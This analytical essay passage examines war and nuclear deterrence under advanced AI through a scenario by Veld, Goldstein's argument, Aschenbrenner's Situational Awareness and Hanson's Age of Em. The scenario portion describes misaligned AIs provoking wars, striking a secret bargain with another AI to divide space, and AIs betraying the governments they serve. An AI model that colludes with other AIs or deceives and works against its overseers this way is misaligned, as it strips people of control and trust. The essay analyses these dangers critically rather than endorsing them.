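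In November the United States tries to win over countries tempted by Agent-4. It offers them 15% of its AI computing power if they let inspectors search their data centres for Agent-4, and it opens its own data centres to foreign inspectors. Its closest allies also get votes on any decision that might give America a decisive strategic advantage. With these concessions a rising power tries to constrain itself, which the White House in *AI 2027* never does. But the countries that refuse see that they would still depend on America, and some threaten to bomb its data centres.

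On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran says it will escalate until America halts its AI progress. Governments in *AI 2027* consider this kind of preventive attack but never carry one out. Russia and China then warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response.

American leaders are tempted to ignore the warnings, as the president did in *AI 2027*, but Elara-3 talks them out of it. It argues that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of the threats and do not fear retaliation as people do. Veld explains in a note that the two AIs expect to become irrelevant in an American-led world, so survival alone is worth little to them, and they think winning whole galaxies justifies a high risk of destruction. Under the condition for a preventive attack, they should fight unless someone offers them a better peace, because they have little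 to lose from war and their later chances are close to zero. The argument is less convincing for nuclear weapons, because human leaders still command those and have the usual reasons to fear nuclear retaliation.

The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and stops there. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably cannot provoke a war big enough to cripple humanity's defences, so they offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% on behalf of America and its allies.

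The bargain is remarkably good for two AIs that would probably lose a war. Suppose Elara-3 had a 90% chance of winning and cared only about its expected share of space. It should then accept a quarter only if war would destroy about 72% of everything at stake, since 0.9 × 0.28 is roughly 0.25. A war on Earth could not destroy distant galaxies. Veld says Elara-3 accepts because it hates the death that war would bring and, like the people it represents, prefers a smaller certain share to a gamble. These motives could explain the deal, especially if Elara-3 values Earth far more than space, but the terms then depend on how cautious Elara-3 is, which Veld never specifies.

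As in *AI 2027*, the AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce both a public arms control treaty and their secret bargain. It needs special chips, which take nearly a year to make. While these are being made, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new model. Intelligence agencies try to keep hidden computing power below 5% of the total, and the United States watches for new biological weapons. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

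The shutdown is a better answer to the commitment problem than anything in *AI 2027*. Fearon's remedy was for the rising side to limit the sources of its new strength, and America does so here. It does not have to promise to behave well once it has superintelligence, because inspectors can see that the machines it would need are switched off.

The treaty could still collapse at any time, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 remain ready to attack if it does. In another note, Veld says a collapse followed by world war is also plausible, and that he chose the peaceful branch largely because it was "more tractable to model". Kokotajlo comments that events move a bit too fast and end a bit too well, and that America might instead have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out. He takes the story seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises, though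 he doesn't say how often.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove their strength to Elara-3 while hiding the weapons that gave them that strength. Japan had the same difficulty with Russia in 1904. The reader also asked why other countries would sign a treaty without knowing why America was giving up its advantage.

The peace does not benefit everyone. Decades later, Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which learn too late that their AIs have betrayed them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, explains how bargaining can produce such results. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for a weak party this may be less than it had before it met the other side. The Chinese government does even worse because it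 has no honest representative in the talks.

### Could AIs make promises that humans cannot?

Advanced AIs would have the same reason as governments to prefer a deal to a wasteful war. They may also be able to avoid the commitment problem if they can read each other's programs.

Game theorists study this possibility with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though mutual cooperation leaves both better off than mutual betrayal. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and betrays otherwise. Nobody can exploit this program, because it never cooperates without proof. Two copies playing each other will both find the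 proof and cooperate if the search is long enough, even though the reasoning looks circular. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with people, who have to rely on facial expressions, contracts, treaties and audits.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that each player can see the other's exact program and knows that this program really commands the other side's weapons. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption. In their experiments with programs that had only partial information about each other, cooperation increased with transparency. However, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) found in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that even when each side can see everything, a program that looks hostile or cooperative may do the opposite. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds that programs able to simulate each other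 can also make new kinds of threats.

Reading each other's code also leaves open who gets what. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) recounts a theorem that programs that read each other can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side more than its opponent could limit it to. The 50/25/25 split might qualify, but so might many others, and the AIs could fight over which to choose.

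In Veld's story, Elara-3 and Agent-4 spend a week in October examining each other, with access to complete memories and records. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is hostile, while the human experts find the results ambiguous. AIs might therefore be able to check each other in ways that governments cannot use. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists the technical problems that must still be solved before one country can prove to another what an AI system will do.

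A common successor such as Consensus-1 avoids some of these difficulties, because AIs that build their enforcer together would not have to work out a rival's intentions. Veld compares this to people accepting a government because it will stop their neighbours from stealing. But the AIs have to survive until the successor is running, and even then they are only fairly certain that it will honour their secret bargain.

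Experimental evidence on how current AI behaves in such situations is limited. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four language models, including GPT-5, play a game in which each player could attack or do nothing. A player did best by attacking while the other did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacked. Two-player games ended in war 65% of the time. This rose to 81.3% with three players and to 100% when two players knew the game would last ten rounds. It fell to 42.5% when two players could exchange messages. Veld's AIs can talk, but there are three of them, and two face a deadline. Chupilkin warns against applying the results to states, and the game is harsh because any attack ends it, leaving no chance to retaliate. The results still count against the idea that AIs settle by default.

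### Goldstein's argument for expecting war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues for pessimism, though about war between AIs and humans. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. His argument starts from Fearon's theory.

1. Two sides will prefer a bargain to war if they agree about the odds and can trust each other to keep it.
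2. AIs and humans would probably disagree about the odds.
3. AIs would gain power quickly and in jumps, so humans could not trust them to keep a bargain made today.
4. AIs and humans would lack shared landmarks for keeping a war limited.
5. War between them is therefore relatively likely, and could easily become total.

Disagreement about who would win can prevent a peaceful deal. Suppose each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the stake. Each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the stake from fighting, and no division can give both sides that much. Goldstein expects such errors because AI benchmarks do not translate into chances of victory, the two sides have never fought before, and they may reason in very different ways. These reasons apply only partly to conflict between AIs. Agent-4 and Deep-2 come from the same line of OpenBrain models and might reason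 alike, but they have never fought Elara-3 and have good reason to bluff.

The argument about shifts in power applies here almost completely. Goldstein points out that AI abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and that AIs may speed up their own improvement. Some bargains would themselves shift power. For example, an agreement to let an AI improve itself even a little would make it stronger in the next round of talks. Two AIs that improved at the same rate might avoid this problem, since only relative power matters. Veld's AIs do not avoid it, and their treaty has to stop AI research altogether, much as Goldstein recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities.

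Goldstein's point about landmarks, which he calls focal points, comes from Schelling, who noticed that enemies often limit a war without any formal agreement by stopping at something obvious, such as a river or the line between nuclear and ordinary weapons. Focal points work best when each side can reciprocate, and an AI may have no cities or civilians to spare in return for ours. This is less of a problem between two AIs, since both have chips and data centres and could agree to spare them. But in Veld's story only Elara-3 cares about people. Its enemies can hold humanity hostage, and it has nothing comparable to threaten, which may help to explain why it gives away so much.

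### Argued, but not modelled

Veld's scenario counts as argued because he gives reasons for the alliance between Agent-4 and Deep-2, for American restraint after the Iranian strike, and for the treaty. But he gives no reason why nuclear-armed governments later fall without a war. In the scenario, deterrence fails between Iran and the United States, though Veld does not claim that this was inevitable.

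*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a simple model in which an AI and human authorities each choose between peace and attack. A single number, Δ, represents the AI's incentive to seize control. If Δ is zero or more, conflict is the only equilibrium.

Veld's scenario would count as modelled only if it gave each side's chance of winning before and during the shutdown, the value each places on Earth and on space, and each side's chance of cheating undetected. Even rough figures would help. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 think the deal has more than about a 13% chance of lasting, three quarters of space is worth more to them than a 10% chance of all of it. America gets only a quarter. If it cared only about its expected share, it would gain by secretly building superintelligence whenever its chance of success was above 25%, even if failure meant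 losing everything. So the side most tempted to break the treaty may be the one Veld presents as trustworthy, and whether the peace lasts depends on how cautious Elara-3 is and how much the inspectors miss.

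## Situational Awareness: the future in which deterrence fails

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI. He thought AI might reach human level by 2027. Hundreds of millions of AI systems could then do a decade's research on AI algorithms in a year or less, and superintelligence would follow. He thought superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, whereas *AI 2027* leaves it unclear whether either country could still retaliate after a first strike.

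### From the Gulf War to the end of deterrence

The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* begins its argument with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and tank sights.

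Superintelligence could open a similar gap much faster. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then matter as much as the coalition's decades-long lead. If AI improved quickly enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

Aschenbrenner separately describes how the leading country could overcome its rival's nuclear forces. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and missile launchers that move by road. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border unnoticed and sabotage the nuclear forces. Robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Superintelligence might also find a method nobody has thought of, such as switching off every nuclear weapon from a distance. Aschenbrenner concludes that the leading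 country could destroy its rival's military power with few casualties of its own.

The Gulf War is weak evidence for this last step. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could miss some Iraqi forces without risking a nuclear strike. It did miss some. Coalition aircraft spent much of the war hunting mobile Scud missile launchers, with very little confirmed success. Aschenbrenner's example for missile defence is an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies intercepted 99%. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the other 1% would have caused three nuclear explosions.

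Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its democratic allies to get this power first, but he warns that China could build power stations and data centres faster than America and steal the algorithms it lacked. He therefore calls for a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years. America would have to rush if its lead were only two months, but a two-year lead would let it spend six months making sure that its AI was safe and later enforce safety rules on everyone else.

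Aschenbrenner considers a treaty with China fanciful. He notes in a footnote that when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large arms cuts in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. A ban on all nuclear weapons would be far less stable, because the first country to build some would dominate the rest. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would have the same weakness. He has been right so far, at least about the prospects for a treaty. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that he still saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement.

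Aschenbrenner proposes that America offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that America will win, rather than negotiate a treaty between equals. America would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept its safety rules and give up their own projects. In a later chapter, *The Project*, he suggests offering America's closest allies something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would get something like Atoms for Peace, the programme under which America shared civilian nuclear technology.

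### What the rival does while the lead grows

The plan depends on China waiting for this offer, and Aschenbrenner knows that it may not. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes at the beginning. In another footnote, he says each country will have only a limited time before someone gains a permanent lead. This gives it a strong reason to disable its enemies' superintelligence clusters, the huge groups of computers that run their AI, before they produce impenetrable missile defences or drone swarms. The deal is meant partly to prevent last-ditch military attacks on the Western project. *The Project* adds that the American government will have to protect its data centres from sabotage and "outright attack".

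These remarks describe the motive for a preventive attack accurately, but Aschenbrenner doesn't work out whether China would act on it. He assumes that China will have to negotiate once its government knows it cannot win the race. But when the American lead becomes clear, China's submarines will still be hidden and its missiles will still work. They will protect it until America has designed, built and deployed the sensors, drones and interceptors. Until then, China can still fight, and it has good reason to think that it soon won't be able to.

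The American promise does not remove the motive, because America would be promising not to interfere just before it gained the power to interfere at will. Suppose the deal would leave China with half of everything at stake if America kept its word, and with nothing if it didn't. If China instead attacked American data centres, it would have a 40% chance of saving the whole stake but would lose a fifth of the stake either way. The attack is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, while the deal is worth 0.5 times the chance that America keeps its promise. With these invented numbers, China should accept the deal only if it puts that chance above 40%. Aschenbrenner warns that anyone with superintelligence will find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, and a Chinese leader who read that warning would have good reason to doubt the promise.

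Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn this problem into an argument against racing. They grant two assumptions that someone like Aschenbrenner needs: that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it, and that governments are rational, understand what is coming and care most about their own survival. America has no reason to race unless both assumptions hold, but if they do, China has a reason to go to war, because a successful American project would destroy the deterrent that China's survival depends on. Katzke and Futerman call the likely attack preemptive, but in Fearon's terms it is preventive.

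An all-out attack would invite nuclear retaliation, which would be as bad for China as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a limited attack with hacking, conventional missiles or possibly tactical nuclear weapons. China might hope to keep the war limited because America would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. This is an example of the stability-instability paradox, because China's nuclear arsenal makes a limited attack safer for China, though superintelligence would eventually destroy that arsenal.

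A conventional strike on data centres may be too dangerous. Pimpale, in the 2026 technical analysis *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that early-warning systems cannot tell a conventional missile from a nuclear one. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, so a strike on them could look like an attempt to kill the country's leaders. Pimpale also suspects that an attack would come too late. A government desperate enough to bomb data centres would probably face a rival that already had powerful AI, and bombing would disrupt the training of new models more than the use of existing ones. In the condition for a preventive attack, the risk of nuclear misunderstanding raises the cost c, and attacking too late lowers p₁, the chance of success. Both favour peace, but Aschenbrenner mentions neither.

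Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war.

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then America would not need to race against it.
- America might hide its progress. This is unlikely, because its electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements would all give it away.
- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself. This requires a very close race.

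The third may be why China doesn't attack in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner can't rely on it, because a race close enough to reassure China would leave America without its healthy lead. A larger lead would make the American project safer from accidents, but it would also frighten China more.

Aschenbrenner's security plans add to the problem. Chinese spies who could steal American models would give China a way to keep up without fighting. He wants to lock down the laboratories to prevent this, which would take away China's best alternative to an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that any American project faces this dilemma, since it will either leak to its rivals or provoke them. They also cite a war game run by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which lagging countries regularly resorted to direct military conflict. "Regularly" doesn't give a frequency, but readers learn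 even less from the exercises behind *AI 2027*.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful than Aschenbrenner about treaties because they see the race as a trust dilemma rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, their argument requires that the racer get 2 and the other 0, although their printed table, read in the usual order, reverses these two numbers. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is therefore better whenever q is more than one ninth, or about 11%, so even rather unreliable inspections could be enough.

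The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they think a country that races risks war, losing control of its AI, and losing its democracy to the few people who command the AI. If winning alone were worth 12, racing would be the better choice even against a rival that held back, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Aschenbrenner believes that a democracy with a two-year lead could manage these dangers, so he would presumably choose a number closer to 12. But because he also expects tremendous incentives for first strikes, he would have to lower that number to account for a likely war.

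Katzke and Futerman also disagree with Aschenbrenner about whether inspectors could detect cheating. They think a superintelligence project would need data centres so large that satellites could see them, but they admit that the project would be harder to detect if developers learned to train such a system across many small sites or with much less computing power. Aschenbrenner's worry about secret crash programmes would then be much more serious.

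*Situational Awareness* therefore argues that nuclear deterrence will not survive superintelligence. Its only answer for the dangerous years before then is that rivals will see they have lost and negotiate, which it asserts without argument.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

The whole argument assumes that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. *AI 2027* draws on the same idea in imagining undersea drones that trail enemy submarines. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) write that the most important question about the AI race is whether nuclear arsenals would survive it, and they are unsure of the answer. If arsenals do survive, they argue, the winner will not rule the world. The winner might prevail in proxy wars, and if America lost the race, it might have to accept Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still defend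 its own territory. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, also includes debate over whether human-level AI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, for reasons Winter-Levy explained in his interview with 80,000 Hours. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen, and the sea distorts the low-frequency sounds that travel furthest. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another, and commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier.

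AI could help find submarines by combining many weak signals. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine leaves a faint wake that satellite radar might detect. Pimpale also describes satellites that shine lasers into the sea, which can find a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface. But magnetic signals weaken with the cube of the distance, lasers can't penetrate cloud or sea ice, and wakes are easiest to detect when a submarine is near the surface. Pimpale concludes that none of these methods would be enough alone. A country with a large lead in AI might still build a working combination in two to four years, because much of the difficulty is in software, where AI is strongest.

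Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the other side could jam the sensors, feed them false data or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A drone that follows a submarine also risks discovery, because the crew can lead it past friendly sensors or warships, a tactic Soviet crews called "delousing". Winter-Levy cited an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. That forecast depends on its assumption about the speed of research. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, 20 years of progress would take two, and no navy could replace its submarines in that time.

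Missile launchers on trucks are easier to find. Russia and China use them for some of their longest-range missiles, and according to Pimpale the trucks stay in known garrisons in peacetime. In a crisis they would scatter, but a large enough group of radar satellites could follow them even through cloud. The United States is developing such a group and plans to launch the first satellites in 2028. But the countermeasures are cheap. A government could cover some remote roads with metal mesh to block radar, add cloth to block cameras, and send out decoy trucks, all within a few months. An attacker would have to build its satellites in secret or strike before the covers went up.

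### Stopping the missiles that survive

An attacker that failed to destroy all of its enemy's weapons would have to shoot down whatever the remaining ones launched. By Pimpale's count, the United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Six interceptors fired at one warhead would stop it about 99% of the time if their misses were independent, since 0.45⁶ is about 0.008. All 44 would then be enough for seven warheads, and one submarine may carry 200. Decoys make the task harder because interceptors can't reliably distinguish them from warheads in space.

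A better time to hit a missile is just after launch, while it is still one large, slow target that has not released its warheads and decoys. This requires interceptors in orbit. Because nobody knows where a missile will come from, the interceptors have to cover the whole planet, so only a few will be close enough when one is launched. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay first published on Substack, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors.

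A submarine with 200 warheads might carry them on 20 missiles. If it launched them all at once, the defence would need at least 32,000 interceptors by the same reckoning, and many more if the missiles climbed faster than the North Korean one. Pimpale believes AI could cut costs enough for a superpower to afford about 100,000 interceptors. These estimates suggest that a missile shield might stop the missiles from one or two surviving submarines, but not those from an intact arsenal.

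The shield would also take years to build, in full view of the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Trump administration's estimate of three years for Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, and calls even this generous. A rival could spend those years adding warheads. China had a little over 200 in 2020 and about 600 in 2025, according to Pentagon figures that Pimpale reports. A rival could also turn to weapons that no missile shield can stop, such as nuclear torpedoes aimed at coastal cities or bombs smuggled in ahead of time.

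### Cutting off the orders

An attacker could try to prevent anyone from ordering the weapons' use instead of destroying them. Many land-based missiles sit in silos at known locations, and their owner can save them only by launching them before the enemy's warheads arrive. For that to happen, Pimpale explains, sensors have to detect the attack and pass the warning to the country's leaders. The leaders have to work out what is happening and send launch codes to the crews, who need time to fire. Even a short delay at any step could be decisive, because missiles from a submarine near the coast could reach inland silos in about ten minutes, and one published estimate is that leaders would need at least 15 minutes just to understand the situation and respond.

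AI might cause such a delay by hacking the warning systems, jamming the radio signals or helping assassins find the leaders. Pimpale thinks AI research would help most directly with hacking, because hacking is almost entirely a problem of software and intelligence. But hacking is also the hardest method to guarantee, and a failed attempt could put the victim on alert. Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons themselves are hard to hack because they use old technology and are not connected to networks. The system that transmits the orders is a more plausible target.

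An attack of this kind works better against silos than against submarines. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that killing a country's leaders and shutting down its internet would delay retaliation by only minutes or hours, because nuclear powers keep backup commanders and hardened satellites. The delay would give the attacker more time to hunt for surviving weapons. But a submarine can stay at sea for months, and the attacker would have to find it before anyone reached its crew.

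A government that feared such an attack could give more commanders the authority to launch. Goldstein and Salib expect some might go further and build "dead hand" systems, which fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. The Soviet Union considered full automation but decided the risk of accidental war was too great. Its Perimeter system instead passed the decision to officers in a bunker if the leadership stopped responding.

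### One hundred targets

An attacker can be very likely to destroy each weapon and still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose it has to destroy 100 weapons and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. On average, one weapon survives. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance against each.

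How much missile defence changes these odds depends on which weapons survive. If each target is a silo holding one single-warhead missile, a shield that stops 90% of missiles raises the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from 37% to about 90%. If a submarine with 200 warheads survives, a shield that stops 90% of them still lets 20 through.

An attack on the command network breaks the assumption of independence. Every weapon that waits for an order depends on that network, so one successful attack could put all 100 out of action at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Suppose the attacker has a 99% chance of disabling the network for as long as it needs to, and otherwise the attack fails completely. Each weapon still has a 99% chance of being out of action, and the expected number of survivors is still one, but the chance of disabling all 100 is now 99%.

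| How the targets fail | Chance of disabling each | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| Independently | 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |
| All together | 0.99 | 1 | 99% |

In the last row, all 100 weapons survive in the remaining 1% of cases, and the attacker faces full retaliation. A single cause can also make many strikes in a physical attack fail together. A leaked plan could send every launcher out of its garrison, and a flaw in the software that recognises submarines could hide a whole class of them. The 37% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. It shows that an attacker has to know a lot about the causes of failure before a 99% success rate should reassure it.

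In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani asked whether the president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A navy can practise tracking its own submarines, and engineers can test interceptors against dummy warheads, but nobody can rehearse destroying another country's entire arsenal within a few minutes, so the attack would be the first full test.

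Some attackers would accept worse odds than others. In the discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a reader suggested that an AI might accept losing 99% of its side, because it could restore itself from copies and rebuild. The essay's writer replied that a democratic American government would need to be almost certain of escaping catastrophic retaliation. Agent-4 and Deep-2 in Veld's scenario are closer to the AI the reader described. Aschenbrenner has American leaders in mind, so his claim requires near-certainty.

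### Would the lead last long enough?

Most of the disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. Winter-Levy expects countermeasures to keep submarines hard to find as long as governments have time to introduce them. But Lalwani, in the same 80,000 Hours interview, said that a very fast takeoff could change the calculation.

Pimpale comes closest to supporting Aschenbrenner, and does so without assuming superintelligence. Pimpale imagines AI in the mid-2030s that can do most programming and office work, and estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could prepare a disarming strike in two to five years. The strike is most likely to succeed if it comes without warning in peacetime, when the mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. Pimpale grants that even then the strike may never become fully reliable, and considers it an open question whether AI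 can speed up the manufacture of military hardware as much as its design.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also assumes superintelligence but is more cautious about what it could achieve against China. It gives an attacker a low chance of overcoming deterrence just by finding and destroying the weapons, though combining a strike with missile defence might work. On whether the United States could overcome China's deterrent, it answers "Probably not", because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. Russia has almost no AI industry, so its arsenal would protect it only for a time. The smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome.

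None of this supports Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a lead of a few months might be decisive. Satellites and interceptors take time to build, and he expects the industrial boom that would produce thousands of interceptors to take years. His case for a lead of months relies on hacking, small drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, and biological weapons. Of these, only hacking could directly stop a submarine from firing, and only if its crew could not fire without a new order. His claim about a lead of two years or more is stronger, particularly against a country with no advanced AI. But the rival he fears is China, which he expects to be a serious competitor in AI and therefore the country best able to protect its arsenal.

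The leading country might also gain control without disarming anyone. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how it could build up overwhelming conventional forces and then make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war. It could add propaganda and sabotage that nobody could trace. The leading country can't know in advance which demand would provoke a nuclear response. If it judged correctly each time, deterrence would fail even though the rival kept its missiles, because the rival would lose most of what they were meant to protect.

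Whether China would launch a preventive attack also depends less on what superintelligence can do than on what China's leaders believe it will soon do. So Aschenbrenner could be right about the danger of war even if he is wrong about submarines. Pimpale expects governments that merely suspect their arsenals are becoming vulnerable to build more warheads, rely more on launching at the first warning, and target each other's AI industries.

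Better evidence could narrow the dispute. Navies could measure the distance at which combined sensors detect a quiet submarine in real sea conditions, with the crew free to use decoys and jamming. Governments could compare the time needed to turn an AI-assisted design into thousands of working satellites or interceptors with the time needed to build decoys and covered roads. They could also check how many of their weapons would be unusable if one network failed, and for how long. A government would keep nearly all of these results secret, especially if it learned that it could find its rival's submarines. The rival would have to guess, and Fearon thought that private information of this kind could lead rational governments to war.

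## The Age of Em: competing cities of emulated minds

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a world with several powerful cities and no obvious leader, whereas Aschenbrenner worries about one country pulling ahead of a single rival. The cities' inhabitants are brain emulations, or "ems". Engineers make an em by scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer, so that it thinks and behaves like the original person. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, and anyone with spare hardware can copy it. Employers copy the best workers by the million, which pushes wages down to little more than the cost of the hardware. Ems live in a few hot, crowded city-states, mostly in virtual reality, and their economy doubles about every month. Humans live outside the cities and support themselves with their investments. The era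 may last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap and applies standard findings from economics, physics and other fields to work out what would follow. When he has to choose a detail, he picks the most likely or simplest option, and he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He claims limited certainty. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by Scott Alexander, he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10% allowing for the chance that they don't.

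### Fewer small wars, more big ones

Hanson expects ems to fight wars. In his summary of the chapter on conflict, he writes that the poverty of ems suggests more war than today, but their age suggests less, since most are mentally 50 or older. Big cities suggest fewer small wars but more big ones. He adds that ems would fear the destruction of war, even though they need not fear death.

Slate Star Codex quotes the book as saying that wars, like cities, are "distributed evenly across all possible war sizes". Small wars are common and huge ones are rare, but no size is typical. If big cities make small wars rarer and big ones more common, an em world could be at peace more of the time than ours and still be more dangerous. Suppose a period has 100 wars that kill 1,000 people each, ten that kill 10,000 each and one that kills 100,000. Halving the number of the smallest wars and doubling the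 number of the largest would cut the total from 111 wars to 62 but raise deaths from 300,000 to 350,000.

The points about poverty and age are weaker because they extrapolate from human populations. Poor countries today often have weak governments, but em cities would have poor residents, strong rulers and enormous total wealth. Residents' ages also matter less if rulers decide whether to go to war, and many human leaders who started wars were well over 50.

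It is also unclear whether to estimate the risk of war using calendar time or the time ems experience. If great wars happen about once a century, two calendar years bring a 2% chance of one. But an em running a thousand times faster than a human experiences 2,000 years in that time, enough for 20 great wars at that rate. The actual risk is probably somewhere between, because ems would quarrel at their own speed but would still need physical time to build weapons.

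### What a three-month delay does

Hanson bases his estimate of growth partly on how long today's factories would take to produce their own mass in machines. We can only infer how such growth would affect the balance of power. Suppose two cities are the same size today and both double every month, but a cooling fault stops one from growing for three months. The other doubles three times and becomes eight times as large. When the delayed city starts growing again, it stays at an eighth of its rival's size unless it can grow faster.

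| Doubling time | Lead after a three-month delay | Delay that produces an eightfold lead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years, as in today's world economy | About 1% | 45 years |
| One month | 8 times | 3 months |
| Three weeks | About 20 times | 9 weeks |

This looks like the kind of shift that causes preventive wars. If a city's chance of winning equaled its share of the two cities' combined size, the delayed city's chance would fall from a half to a ninth. Under Powell's condition, it would have a reason to fight immediately if war would destroy less than about 28% of the stake. An attacker would also be tempted, since destroying seven eighths of an equal rival's industry would put the rival three months behind permanently.

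But to an em running at a thousand times human speed, a month feels like 83 years and the three-month delay feels like 250. To such an em, the em economy grows more slowly than ours does to us. The delayed city's chance of winning would fall by at most a fifth of a percentage point for each year its rulers experienced. Applied to one such year at a time, Powell's condition favours war only if fighting would destroy less than about 0.2% of the stake. The cities could therefore keep the peace by adjusting their bargain once every em year, which is about every nine hours of ordinary time.

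Fast bargaining works only if the cities have something they can hand over just as quickly. They could transfer money or computing time in seconds, but Hanson notes that even moving goods across one city seems very slow to a fast em. A surprise attack or a sudden discovery could also shift power before anyone had time to bargain.

Fast growth also makes conquest less worthwhile. A city that captured an equal rival intact would double in size, but it could do the same by growing peacefully for a month. If the war set it back by more than a month's growth, its only reason to fight would be fear of the rival. Other cities make war even less attractive. If two of five equal cities each destroyed seven eighths of the other, both would end up an eighth the size of the remaining three. These reasons for restraint would weaken once the cities ran out of room to grow. According to Reason's *Artificial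 Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson thinks the economies that come after the ems could fill the Earth within a few decades.

The most dangerous time may be the beginning, when the first em city is growing and ordinary countries still have most of the weapons. Suppose that city starts with a thousandth of the world economy and doubles every month while everyone else barely grows. Its economy would match the rest of the world's in ten months. Human governments with nuclear arsenals could foresee this and would have a strong motive to stop it.

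Hanson says ems need fast computers, brain scanners and accurate models of brain cells, and how much warning people get depends on which of these arrives last. If computers are last, many people will see the change coming and take part in it, but if cell models are last, a few will get ems first and surprise everyone else. He recommends speeding up research on cell models, which would make that surprise less likely.

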